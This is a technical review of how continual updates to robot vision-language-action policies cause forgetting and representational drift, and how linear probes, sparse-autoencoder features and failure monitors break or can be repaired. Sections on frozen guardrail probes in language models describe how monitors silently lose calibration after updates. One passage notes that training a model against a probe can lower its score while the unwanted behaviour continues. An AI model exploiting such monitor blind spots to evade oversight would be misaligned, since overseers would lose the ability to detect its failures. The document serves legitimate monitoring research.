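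A robot can lose a skill without any change in its network. Its policy outputs scaled numbers, which the robot's software converts into movements using stored statistics. Suppose an output of 0.5 means 5 cm when the stored range is 10 cm. If an update replaces that range with 4 cm, the same output moves the arm only 2 cm, and the gripper misses the object. Zhu and colleagues got the best results by keeping the first task's statistics for all later tasks, in both training and testing. When a robot loses a skill, an inspector should check these statistics before concluding that the weights caused the loss.

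## Old skills that survive only in familiar conditions

Experience replay can preserve a robot's old skills in the conditions of its training data, while the same skills fail when the camera is moved or the instruction is reworded. Ruiz and colleagues showed this with Pi0 by testing every checkpoint on both the ordinary LIBERO tasks and the disturbed versions in LIBERO-Plus. They also measured how the network's representations changed across checkpoints. Their methods are useful when a probe stops working after an update, because the network may have lost the information or may only have moved it.

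### Ten tasks, tested twice

Ruiz and colleagues trained with the replay recipe of Huihan Liu and colleagues, saved a checkpoint after each of a suite's ten tasks, and tested it on all the tasks learned so far. The ordinary test used 50 fixed starting arrangements per task. LIBERO-Plus usually supplied 30 to 50 scenes per task for each of its seven kinds of change.

The table gives Pi0's success rate right after it learned a task, followed by its forgetting score (negative backward transfer, the average drop on earlier tasks). The figures for disturbed conditions are averages over the seven kinds of change.

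| Suite | Success after learning, ordinary | Success after learning, disturbed | Forgetting, ordinary | Forgetting, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.026 | 0.40 |
| LIBERO-Object | 0.91 | 0.64 | −0.005 | 0.48 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 0.72 | 0.47 | −0.017 | 0.42 |
| LIBERO-10 | 0.56 | 0.18 | −0.036 | 0.16 |

In ordinary conditions, Pi0 forgot almost nothing, and on three suites later training slightly improved its performance on old tasks. But in disturbed conditions, success on an old task often fell to about zero after training on only one or two more tasks.

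Pi0's forgetting score of 0.16 on LIBERO-10 is a large loss because its success rate there started at only 0.18. Dividing each forgetting score under disturbance by the starting success rate gives a loss of about three quarters on LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Object, and about nine tenths on LIBERO-Goal and LIBERO-10. These figures are slightly too low because they count the last task in each sequence, which had no training after it, as zero forgetting. The average loss on the other nine tasks is about 11% larger.

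Part of the gap between the two tests is not due to forgetting. Disturbed scenes lowered Pi0's success rate by 0.25 to 0.38 as soon as it had learned a task, and the drop depended heavily on the kind of disturbance. On LIBERO-Spatial, the success rate right after learning was 0.86 with changed lighting but 0.26 with a changed starting pose. The forgetting score excludes this initial drop because it measures only what Pi0 lost afterwards.

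Ruiz and colleagues suspect that the replay buffer explains why old skills survive only in familiar conditions. The buffer holds only frames from ordinary conditions, so training corrects changes that spoil the policy's actions on those frames, but not changes that spoil its actions only when the camera has moved. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training a second Pi0 with disturbed frames in the buffer. A fleet that collects recordings at many stations might store more varied frames and lose less of its old skills.

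An operator could catch the problem by repeating the disturbed tests after each update, but that takes many runs. LIBERO-Plus averages about 2,500 variants per suite, so at one minute per run, a single real arm would need more than 40 hours to test each new version on one suite. Measuring the network's internal representations on stored frames takes no robot time, which is one reason to do it.

### The same exceptions under every disturbance

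On LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Object, some checkpoints could still do some old tasks in disturbed scenes, and these were largely the same checkpoints and tasks whichever disturbance Ruiz and colleagues applied. Across all old tasks and later checkpoints, the average correlation between success rates under each pair of disturbances was 0.73 on LIBERO-Spatial and 0.82 on LIBERO-Object. Correcting for how easy each task was in ordinary conditions hardly changed these correlations. On the other two suites, success rates were too close to zero to show a pattern.

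The same exceptions appeared under every disturbance. If Pi0 had separately lost its ability to handle new camera angles and its ability to handle new wording, different old tasks should have survived in each case, so Ruiz and colleagues suggest a common cause in the representations. But an old task might instead survive because the latest task happens to need a similar movement. That would also produce the same exceptions under every disturbance, without any shared fault in how the network encodes the scene.

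### Centered kernel alignment and matched recordings

To follow the representations, Ruiz and colleagues saved activations at three points: after the image encoder, after the language backbone has combined images and words, and in the action expert. They averaged each set into one vector per frame (keeping the cameras separate for the image encoder). They then compared checkpoints with centered kernel alignment (CKA):

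$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y_c^{\top} X_c \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_c^{\top} X_c \rVert_F \,\lVert Y_c^{\top} Y_c \rVert_F}$$

Each row of $X$ holds the old checkpoint's activations for one frame, and the same row of $Y$ holds the new checkpoint's activations for that frame. The subscript $c$ means that each column's average has been subtracted, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a lower score means more drift.

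Suppose a layer has a single neuron, and the old checkpoint gives −1, 0 and 1 for three frames with the bowl on the left, in the middle and on the right. If the new checkpoint gives 1, 0 and −1, the products of the old and new values add up to −2, and CKA is $(-2)^2/(2 \times 2) = 1$. The flipped sign doesn't lower CKA because it leaves the distances between the frames unchanged. If the new checkpoint instead gives 1, −2 and 1, it distinguishes only the middle from the sides, the products add up to 0, and CKA is 0.

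The same holds for patterns across many neurons. CKA compares two tables of frame-to-frame similarities, and *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it as the cosine of the angle between those tables. Rotating all the activation vectors together, or multiplying them all by the same number, therefore leaves the score unchanged. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), which also used CKA, notes that other linear changes can lower it.

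*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed CKA, which ignores only some linear changes, because measures that ignore every invertible linear change become meaningless when a layer has more neurons than there are frames. With so many coefficients to choose, some linear map can match almost any two sets of activations, so these measures rate almost any two sets as similar.

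The comparison works only if each row of $X$ and the same row of $Y$ come from the same frame. If each checkpoint controlled the arm, a low score could reflect different images rather than a different encoding. Ruiz and colleagues therefore recorded trajectories in advance and fed them to every checkpoint, a procedure called teacher forcing. They saved activations at the points where Pi0 would normally compute a new chunk.

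The action expert starts from random noise, so the researchers also gave every checkpoint the same noise for the same frame. They used only the first of the ten denoising steps, because at later steps the input already contains each checkpoint's own corrections. However, the activations at the first step still reflect a good deal of noise.

The recordings are the weakest part of this design. Those for ordinary conditions came from the final checkpoint, but those for disturbed conditions came from the checkpoint that had just learned the task, because the final one succeeded too rarely there. A difference in drift between ordinary and disturbed scenes could therefore come partly from the change of checkpoint. Ruiz and colleagues argue that this can't explain the whole difference, since the image encoder received the same frames and its drift differed by at most 0.02 between the two conditions.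 They still advise caution about the size of the gap. Recording both sets with one independent controller, or with a person steering, would rule out this explanation.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

CKA compares two checkpoints on one set of frames. Ruiz and colleagues also wanted to know how differently a single checkpoint encodes ordinary and disturbed scenes, where no frame in one set has a partner in the other. For this they used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two clouds of vectors:

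$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} k(x_i,x_j)}{n(n-1)} + \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} k(y_i,y_j)}{m(m-1)} - \frac{2\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j)}{nm}$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the vectors from ordinary scenes and $y_1,\dots,y_m$ are the vectors from disturbed scenes. The similarity $k(x,y) = \exp(-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$ is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 for distant ones. The width $\sigma$ is the median distance between vectors in the combined set.

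The formula adds the average similarity within each cloud and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. If the average is 0.8 within each cloud and 0.5 between them, the result is $0.8 + 0.8 - 1.0 = 0.6$. If the average between them is also 0.8, the result is 0, and the measure shows no difference.

Ruiz and colleagues took only 6 to 12 frames from each run because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The policy controlled the arm during these runs, which avoids the problem with the recordings but creates another. An arm that fails and hovers over the table produces different pictures from one that succeeds, so a large discrepancy can be a result of failure as well as a cause of it.

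Both measures showed the same pattern as the success rates. For each measure, Ruiz and colleagues correlated the values for all tasks and checkpoints under one disturbance with those under another. For the backbone's activations, the average correlations were between 0.64 and 0.84 on all four suites, including LIBERO-Goal and LIBERO-10, where the success rates were too low to reveal a pattern. No pair of disturbances had a negative correlation. The finding supports a representational change shared across disturbances, but it doesn't establish that this change made the arm fail.

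### Where the drift is, and what the component swap measured

In ordinary conditions, all three parts of the network drifted little between learning a task and the end of training. In disturbed conditions, the image encoder again drifted little, the backbone's output drifted slightly but consistently more, and the action expert drifted most. The action expert's drift also varied most between tasks, partly because of the noise in its input.

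This seems to conflict with the component swap by Huihan Liu and colleagues, in which a newer backbone did more harm than a newer action expert. But the swap used only ten stored samples per task, while Ruiz and colleagues stored 1,000. The measures also differ, since a swap measures how much a part's new weights reduce success, while CKA measures how much the activations at a given point in the network have changed, whatever the cause.

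The action expert's activations depend on the backbone's output, so CKA would show drift in the action expert even if an update changed only the backbone's weights. A small change in the backbone can also do great harm if it falls along the few directions that the action expert depends on. The backbone may therefore be the main cause of the problem even if the largest change appears in the action expert. Running the recorded frames through hybrids of old and new parts, and computing CKA for each, would show how much of the action expert's drift comes from its own weights.

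These results seem to weaken one earlier doubt about the swap, which was that the training recipe left part of the backbone freer to change. Ruiz and colleagues also gave the image encoder the most freedom to change, yet it drifted least. Freedom to change therefore doesn't by itself determine where drift occurs, at least when there is plenty of replay.

### Probes that fail in disturbed scenes

Low success and high drift still leave open whether Pi0 had lost track of the objects. Ruiz and colleagues tested this with linear probes for the position of the gripper and the position of the object to be moved. They used each probe in three ways:

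- fitted and tested on ordinary scenes
- fitted on ordinary scenes and tested on disturbed ones
- fitted and tested on disturbed scenes

The probe fitted on ordinary scenes and tested on disturbed ones had the worst score of the three in 96.6% of cases for the gripper and 92.9% for the object. For the object's position, its median R-squared was −1.32 in the backbone's output and −3.33 in the action expert, far worse than always guessing the average. Probes fitted on disturbed scenes did much better in most cases, though usually not as well as probes fitted and tested on ordinary scenes. The object's position was therefore still largely encoded in disturbed scenes, but in a form that the probe fitted on ordinary scenes could not decode.

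Ruiz and colleagues call this misalignment, which may explain the failures. The action expert also learned from ordinary scenes how to turn activations into movements. If it depends on the same directions as the old probe, it will send the arm to the wrong place even though the right position is in the activations. This explanation is an inference, because Ruiz and colleagues did not intervene on the activations to test it, and Jiang and colleagues' target swaps showed that information can be present in a VLA without guiding the arm.

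The very low scores also somewhat exaggerate the mismatch. The probes were fitted by ordinary least squares with no penalty on large coefficients, so they can produce wild estimates on inputs unlike those they were fitted on, even when the network's encoding has changed only a little. A penalised probe would give a fairer comparison.

All the evidence comes from one model, one replay recipe and one training run per suite. The spread in the forgetting scores, such as 0.40 ± 0.13 on LIBERO-Spatial, describes differences between the seven disturbances, not between repeated training runs. A few combinations of task and disturbance had only four scenes. The collapse is so large and consistent that these limits cast little doubt on it in this setup, but the results might differ with another VLA or a more varied replay buffer.

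The probe test also doesn't show how an update affects a probe, which is what an inspector most needs to know. Each probe was fitted and tested at a single checkpoint, so the test measures transfer across conditions but not across updates. Some of the mismatch may have existed since Pi0 first learned the task. To measure an update's effect, an inspector would have to fit a probe before the update and test the same probe afterward.

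### What each measure can miss

A two-neuron example shows what could happen to such a probe. Suppose the old checkpoint encodes a frame as $(a, b)$, where $a$ is the bowl's position and $b$ is some other property. Both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and they are independent. The old probe outputs the first number, which is exactly $a$. An update then rotates the representation by an angle $t$:

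$$(a, b) \;\rightarrow\; (a\cos t - b\sin t,\;\; a\sin t + b\cos t)$$

The old probe still outputs the first number, so its error is now $a(1-\cos t) + b\sin t$. The average squared error is

$$(1-\cos t)^2 + \sin^2 t = 2 - 2\cos t$$

and since the variance of $a$ is 1,

$$R^2 = 1 - (2 - 2\cos t) = 2\cos t - 1$$

At 60 degrees the old probe does no better than guessing the average, and at 90 degrees its score is −1. CKA stays at 1 at every angle because rotation doesn't change the similarities between frames. A new probe would recover $a$ perfectly by adding $\cos t$ times the first number to $\sin t$ times the second.

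Other changes produce other combinations of scores. The table adds three examples, in which all signals are assumed to be normally distributed. The MMD column gives the maximum mean discrepancy between the old and new activations.

| Change | CKA | MMD² | Old probe, R² | New probe, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 30° | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Rotation by 60° | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rotation by 90° | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
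| Adding 2 to the first number | 1 | above 0 | −3 | 1 |
| Replacing $b$ with an unrelated signal | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Erasing $a$, where it was a tenth the size of $b$ | 0.99995 | just above 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row should worry an inspector most, because CKA gives more weight to large signals and can stay above 0.999 even when the network has completely lost the bowl's position. In the row above it, CKA falls a lot, but the change makes no difference to anyone who only needs to know where the bowl is. MMD is 0 under any rotation here because the cloud keeps its shape, even though every frame has moved within it.

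The old probe responds to most of these changes but doesn't show which one occurred. A new probe can distinguish a signal that moved from one that was lost, but only if the inspector chose to test for that quantity and a linear formula can extract it. None of the four columns shows whether the policy uses $a$.

### Fixed probes in language models that change

The tests of fixed probes across real updates come from language models, where companies use probes to flag dangerous requests. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted probes on two open models and kept the probes unchanged while the models went through twelve kinds of update. The probes covered four topics, including harmful requests and personal data.

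| Update | Cases where AUROC fell by at least 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Quantization (storing weights or activations with fewer bits) | 1% to 3% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 43% |
| Fine-tuning a quantized model with LoRA | 54% |

How often a probe's AUROC dropped depended as much on the probe's topic as on the update. Across all updates, probes for personal data had such a drop in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes for whether a request should be refused. In a sample of 42 cases, newly fitted probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. So the information had mostly survived, as it did with Pi0 in disturbed scenes, though here the weights had changed rather than the inputs.

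How far a probe's direction turns depends on the stage of training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) fitted new probes at several stages of two Olmo models and compared their directions. The cosine between the base model's direction and those from later stages was 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger, or turns of about 44 and 34 degrees. Between the later stages, the cosine was at least 0.998, a turn of under 4 degrees. If these were pure rotations like the one above, an old probe's R-squared would fall to 0.44 and 0.66 between the base model and the later stages, but would hardly fall between the later stages. Small updates late in training may therefore each do little damage to old probes, though the damage could add up over many releases.

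AUROC can stay the same despite a serious failure, because it measures only whether harmful cases score higher than harmless ones, while an alarm also needs a threshold. Suppose harmless cases have normally distributed scores and the operator sets the threshold so that 1% of them trigger the alarm. If an update then raises every score by one standard deviation of the harmless scores, the ranking stays the same, but about 9% of harmless cases now trigger the alarm.

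In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) ran 18 tests comparing frozen guardrail probes before and after updates to public language models. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, so an operator who watched only AUROC would have missed two problems. False alarms at least doubled in ten tests, and in the worst one they rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In another test, false alarms fell to about a twentieth of their earlier rate, but the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught also fell, from 74% to 37%.

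Eight of the ten large rises were in the first nine tests, which mostly compared a base model with the assistant built from it. Turning a base model into an assistant changes it more than a routine update does, but those tests also used a different prompt format, which may explain part of the result. CKA was not a reliable warning sign. Between two successive versions of Llama 3, it stayed above 0.99 at every layer measured, while false alarms roughly tripled.

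The robot monitor of Bhardwaj and colleagues also depends on a probe, here on Pi0.5's activations, and a threshold for raising the alarm. They tested it on a fixed policy, so it is unknown how its false-alarm rate would change in a fleet that keeps updating. But these results make it unsafe to assume that a good AUROC means the old threshold still works.

### Refitting and realigning an old probe

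An inspector with stored recordings has two ways to repair a probe. She can fit a new one, which requires the true value for each frame, such as the bowl's measured position. Or she can keep the old probe and translate the new activations into the old format, a method called realignment:

1. Before the update, she passes a set of frames through the old checkpoint and saves the activations $x_j$.
2. After the update, she passes the same frames through the new checkpoint and saves $y_j$.
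3. She fits a matrix $A$ that makes $A y_j$ as close as possible to $x_j$ over all frames.
4. From then on, she applies the old probe to $A y$ instead of $y$.

Realignment needs no labels, so nobody has to measure the bowl's position in every frame on a real robot. In the rotation example, $A$ turns the activations back by $t$, and the old probe works perfectly again. If the bowl's position has been erased from the activations, no matrix can recover it.

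Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations of model, probe and update, and it repaired all 111 that needed repair. The criterion was lenient, requiring recovery of only half of the lost AUROC, but recovery was often close to complete. Probes for personal data returned to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. When Duan shuffled the pairs so that each new activation had the wrong partner, performance got worse, so the matched recordings were essential.

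Realignment is less dependable for thresholds. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map in 27 cases each. The false-alarm rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with an unrestricted linear map (ridge regression), and in 13 with a map that could only rotate or reflect the activations. Resetting the threshold worked better. They scored 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the updated model and chose the threshold that 1% of the prompts exceeded. This brought the false-alarm rate within about 2% of the intended rate in the nine tests where they tried it, but it can't restore detection that the update has weakened.

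Stored data may be less suitable for setting a probe's threshold on a robot than on a language model, because a robot's normal camera frames change with its policy, while harmless prompts remain representative after an update. The operator can use old recordings to realign the probe, but she needs fresh runs of the new policy to set the threshold.

A different approach makes probes less sensitive to rotation from the start. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each activation by its similarity to fixed reference examples, called anchors. If the network encodes the anchors again after an update, a rotation turns them along with all other activations, so the angles between activations and anchors stay the same. On one 7-billion-parameter language model, a short fine-tuning run lowered the scores of ordinary probes by 8.1 points,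 while the anchored probes lost 0.1 to 1.2 points on average across the updates.

Old probes are riskier to rely on when the operator trains the policy to lower their scores. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a fixed probe's score can then fall while the unwanted behavior continues. The study compares fixed probes with ones updated or refitted after each change to the model. Inspectors should therefore keep probes used in training separate from those used as evidence.

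None of these repairs has been tested on a continually learning VLA. Ruiz and colleagues' results suggest that if the inspector fits the map $A$ only on frames from ordinary conditions, it may fail when the camera has been moved, as their probes did. Her stored set should therefore include disturbed scenes, with some held back to check the map.

Realignment also corrects only the inspector's reading of the activations, because the action expert still receives them untranslated. To test whether misalignment contributes to the failure, a researcher could insert such a map inside Pi0. She would film each scene from the usual and the moved camera at once, fit a map from the moved camera's backbone activations to the usual camera's, and apply it before the action expert. If the arm then succeeded under the moved camera, misalignment would have been a cause of the failure. If the arm still failed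 even though the old probe was accurate again, something else would have to explain the failure.

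## Named internal features as a failure monitor

A linear probe can only read out a quantity that a researcher has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead splits a network's activations into thousands of learned directions, called features, and researchers then look for a meaning for each one. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) presents MIND, a failure monitor for VLAs built on such features. When an attempt starts to go wrong, MIND raises an alarm and lists the named features that contributed most to it. This could be more useful to an operator than a failure score alone, but only while the names are right, and an update to the policy could make them wrong.

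### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

The autoencoder has two parts. For an activation vector $x$, the encoder computes one number per feature:

$$\alpha_i(x) = \gamma_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^{\top}x + b_i)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature can be completely off. Training sets the coefficients $w_i$, the constant $b_i$ and the scale $\gamma_i$. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of the features' directions $u_i$, each of length 1:

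$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,u_i$$

Both parts learn together by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i \alpha_i(x)$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity, so that few features are active at once. Suppose $x = (1.2,\,1.6)$ and the available directions are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6,\,0.8)$. The decoder can rebuild $x$ exactly from 1.2 of the first direction and 1.6 of the second, for a total activity of 2.8. It can also rebuild $x$ from 2 of the third direction alone, for a total of 2. The penalty favours the single feature, so a pattern that often occurs as a unit tends to get its own direction.

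Ahmed and colleagues call the whole set of features a dictionary. Their dictionary for layer 20 of OpenVLA has 16,384 features, four times the layer's width, and about 50 are active for any one vector. They fit it without labels, on each token separately (an image patch, a word of the instruction or a part of the coming action) rather than on the average of each frame's tokens.

### Finding a name and testing it

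The paper explains the method with a robot that has to pick up a black bowl, using an invented dictionary of only six features. At one frame, while the arm is still coming down, they have these values:

| Feature | Name | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arm approaching the bowl | 0.8 |
| 2 | Gripper near the bowl | 0 |
| 3 | Gripper closing next | 1.2 |
| 4 | Bowl grasped | 0 |
| 5 | Bowl lifted | 0 |
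| 6 | Arm going down next | 0.5 |

Someone watching this attempt would see only the gripper closing short of the bowl, but the features suggest why. If the policy had misjudged the bowl's position, feature 2 should also have been on. It was off, so MIND reports that the gripper closed too early.

The names come from a list of concepts that the researchers fixed before looking at any activations. Some concepts describe the state of the scene and others the policy's next action, and the simulator labels every frame with them. For each pair of feature and concept, the researchers compute

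$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{firings where the concept is true}}{\text{all firings}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{firings where the concept is true}}{\text{all cases where the concept is true}}$$

A concept qualifies as a feature's name if the feature fires at least 50 times and matches the concept with a precision of at least 0.9 and a recall of at least 0.05. If several concepts qualify, the one with the highest recall becomes the name. For example, if the recordings contain 1,000 frames just before the gripper closes, and a feature fires on 190 of them and on 10 other frames, its precision is 0.95 and its recall is 0.19. "Gripper closing next" therefore qualifies as its name. The rule is applied at four firing thresholds, from zero to 30% of the feature's maximum activation.

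The name must then pass the same test on episodes that were not used to choose it. The feature's firings must come from at least five episodes, with no more than half from any one episode. For OpenVLA, the held-out episodes included starting arrangements and a whole task that the researchers had left out of the fitting. Features in the dictionary had names for both states and actions that passed on these episodes, while no names passed for individual neurons or for a dictionary fitted on an untrained copy of OpenVLA.

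Because the recall threshold is low, a feature can be named after a concept while missing 95% of the cases where the concept is true. It is therefore much better evidence when it is active than when it is inactive. Several features can share a name, which helps, but MIND also treats inactivity as informative, and an inactive "bowl grasped" feature doesn't prove that the policy failed to encode the grasp. On the real robot, linear probes could decode every concept on the list with a median AUROC above 0.99, although the dictionary had no validly named feature for many of them.

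### Clamping a feature

To test whether the policy uses a feature, Ahmed and colleagues clamp its activation at 1.5 times its highest recorded value while the simulated robot works, and measure which way the arm moves. For 12 of 14 motion concepts on OpenVLA, clamping one feature raised the share of steps in which the arm moved in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. Clamping other active features, or pushing the activations along random directions, never raised that share by more than 8 percentage points. The two exceptions were downward movements, where the share rose from 34% to 68% in one suite and from 35% to 54% in another.

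On simulated Pi0.5, clamping the feature named for movement along +x moved the arm the wrong way, lowering the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. Linear probes fitted to predict the same movement also pointed against the direction that causes it, so the naming rule was probably not at fault. The feature does affect movement, but predicting the effect of an intervention from its name gives the wrong sign. The clamps covered only action features, so there is no such evidence that the policy acts on the feature for "bowl grasped" or any other state.

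### From features to an alarm

For each named feature, MIND keeps five numbers at every step: whether the feature is on, how often it was on over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it switched on or off over the last 16. A logistic model combines them into one score:

$$s_t = w^{\top}z_t + w_0$$

The researchers fit the weights $w$ to separate frames of successful attempts from frames of failed ones, counting a failed attempt only from the point where it went wrong. They set the threshold so that about 5% of the successful attempts used for fitting would trigger an alarm. The alarm goes off only if the score stays above the threshold for three frames in a row.

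Because the score is a weighted sum, it splits exactly into contributions:

$$s_t - \bar{s} = \sum_j w_j\,(z_{t,j} - \bar{z}_j)$$

where the bar marks the average over successful frames. Suppose "gripper closing next" was on in 12 of the last 16 frames, compared with 4 in a typical success, and this number has a weight of 4. It contributes $4 \times (0.75 - 0.25) = 2$. If "bowl grasped" has a weight of −3 and was never on, but is on half the time in a typical success, it adds $-3 \times (0 - 0.5) = 1.5$. MIND adds up the contributions for each concept and ranks them, and a language model turns the record into a short note.

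In one real failure on the black-bowl task, OpenVLA's alarm came at step 66, which was 32 steps after the attempt had gone wrong. The decision to close the gripper accounted for 30% of the evidence and a forward movement for 13%. The largest share, 32%, came from features that are active in every ordinary frame but had switched off. Their inactivity can be a good warning sign, but an operator can't tell from it what to fix.

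### How well the alarm works

Ahmed and colleagues compared MIND with a monitor that uses the full activation without separating it into named features. LingBot-VLA, in the table, is another VLA with a separate action expert.

| Policy and task | AUROC, full activation | AUROC, named features | False alarms, full activation | False alarms, named features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2% | 3% |
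| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Object | 0.91 | 0.89 | 7% | 5% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 0.92 | 0.92 | 7% | 5% |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.60 | 0.58 | 4% | 4% |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.63 | 0.72 | 3% | 2% |
| Pi0.5, four LIBERO tasks | 0.988 | 0.991 | 6% | 3% |
| Pi0.5 on a real arm, pot and lid | 0.74 | 0.70 | 13% | 13% |
| Pi0.5 on a real arm, stacking cups | 0.61 | 0.60 | 13% | 0% |

The main result is that using named features loses little accuracy. The evidence that they improve detection is weaker. On simulated Pi0.5, the 95% intervals are 0.980 to 1.000 for the named features and 0.973 to 0.999 for the full activation, so the two are tied. MIND had half the false alarms, but that was about three instead of five in 88 successful attempts. Its alarms did come earlier, at a median of 10 steps after the failure began compared with 25.

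The 0.991 also comes from a decision-tree model, which Ahmed and colleagues used for the named features on this policy. Only the linear score can be split exactly into contributions, so the most accurate version of the monitor is not the easiest to explain.

On the real arm, the interval is 0.44 to 0.95 for the pot-and-lid task and 0.33 to 0.86 for the cups, so neither result rules out guessing. Each task had only eight successful attempts. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the poor scores mainly to short recordings, because the operator stopped a failing arm about two seconds after it went wrong. To check, they cut OpenVLA's simulated data to the same number of attempts, and its AUROC still reached 0.86 to 1.00. Other variants of the monitor scored 0.84 and 0.70 on the two real tasks. The researchers designed these variants before fitting but reported the best of several, so those figures are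 probably optimistic.

The explanations are less reliable than the alarms. The note gave the right category for only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, and a simple mechanical rule applied to the same record got 16 right. A better language model would therefore probably not help much. The list of concepts lacks the task stages that would distinguish one kind of failure from another. Features can also activate at the wrong time. On the real arm, features for holding the lid activated briefly in attempts where the arm never grasped it. This may be partly because the alarm counts any activation above zero, whereas a feature's name may have passed its test only for stronger activations.

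### Memorised and general features

MIND depends on features that keep their meaning in new episodes, and an earlier study found few of them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) divided features into general and memorised. General features respond to the same event, such as a grasp, across many scenes, while memorised features respond to one or two particular scenes, usually for most of the episode. They labelled 30 features by hand for each of two datasets, LIBERO and DROID, and fitted a classifier to four statistics: how many episodes a feature is active in, how often it switches on per episode, how strong its peaks are, and how long each activation lasts.

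| Policy | Features classified | Memorised |
|---|---|---|
| Pi0.5, fine-tuned on LIBERO | 7,175 | 97.4% |
| Pi0.5, fine-tuned on DROID | 6,649 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned on LIBERO | 9,389 | 99.6% |

The few general features could be meaningful. One was active when the gripper was above its target just before a grasp. When Swann and colleagues added that feature's direction to the activations, the simulated arm hovered over objects instead of picking them up.

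Ahmed and colleagues argue that the high share of memorised features results from Swann and colleagues' method, which averaged all the tokens of a frame into one vector before fitting the autoencoder and then had a person judge what each feature meant. Averaging could well hide a feature that is active at only one word or one part of the upcoming action. But this explanation is untested, because the four ablations of MIND don't include a dictionary fitted on averaged tokens.

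Swann and colleagues tried fitting on separate tokens and found the features less interpretable, with fewer than ten general features per layer. This isn't a fair test of MIND's argument either, because they still averaged all the patches of each camera image to save storage.

The two papers' figures are also closer than the argument suggests. On OpenVLA, MIND found at most 59 features per suite whose names held for new starting arrangements, or 0.4% of its dictionary. Swann and colleagues classed about 0.4% of OpenVLA's features as general. The unnamed features in MIND are not necessarily memorised, since the researchers tested only the concepts on their list. Swann and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier can label general features as memorised. It mislabelled one feature that responded to the arm's home position in 73% of episodes, because the feature switched on only once per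 episode. It also mislabelled a feature for grasping lids of any kind, because few episodes involve lids.

MIND therefore shows that some features, though not necessarily most, are general enough to name and test. Fitting both kinds of dictionary on the same recordings and applying both definitions to each dictionary would show how much the averaging matters. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) has since added three more statistics to the classifier to compare different kinds of robot policy, but it still relies on hand-labelled features.

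Swann and colleagues also looked at how the features change during training, which matters more for a robot that keeps learning. As they fine-tuned Pi0.5 on DROID, the average feature was active in fewer episodes and stayed on for longer in each, both signs of memorisation. Training with knowledge insulation, which stops the action expert's training signal from altering the backbone, appeared to reverse this. The effect is small. The median probability the classifier gave to a feature being general fell from 0.190 after 10,000 steps to 0.181 after 30,000 and was still 0.181 after 90,000, compared with 0.206 under knowledge insulation. The researchers say the results only weakly support using these statistics as a measure of generality.

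### Two dictionaries for the same policy

Even if a network isn't updated, two dictionaries for it can differ because their training starts from random weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only 30% of the features in large autoencoders, fitted on part of the language model Llama 3 8B, reappeared with a different random start. In MIND, two dictionaries for OpenVLA shared 81% to 83% of their named features, 73% of them under the same name.

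These percentages don't show that robot policies have more stable features than language models, because Paulo and Belrose counted all features, while MIND counted only those that had passed its naming test. MIND also uses ReLU with a penalty on activity, which Paulo and Belrose found more stable than the common alternative of keeping a fixed number of the strongest features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect named features to be more stable. In its experiments, the features that reappeared across random starts carried most of the useful signal, while the others had little individual effect.

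They also found that unstable features can reflect something real. If a property of the world occupies a plane in activation space, two dictionaries may describe that plane with different pairs of directions. None of the individual features match, even though both dictionaries cover the same plane.

If an inspector fits a new dictionary after an update and a fifth of the named features are missing, the update may not have caused the loss. She needs a baseline, which she can get by fitting two dictionaries on the old version and counting how many named features differ between them.

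### Features scored against the arm's movements

MIND's names depend on a list of concepts that someone has to write. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) instead look for features that change when the arm does something notable. They first reduce the gripper's path to a few waypoints, chosen so that straight lines between them stay close to the real path. They then use the camera images, the arm's state and the time in the episode to group waypoints from different runs of a task into recurring events, such as a grasp or a release.

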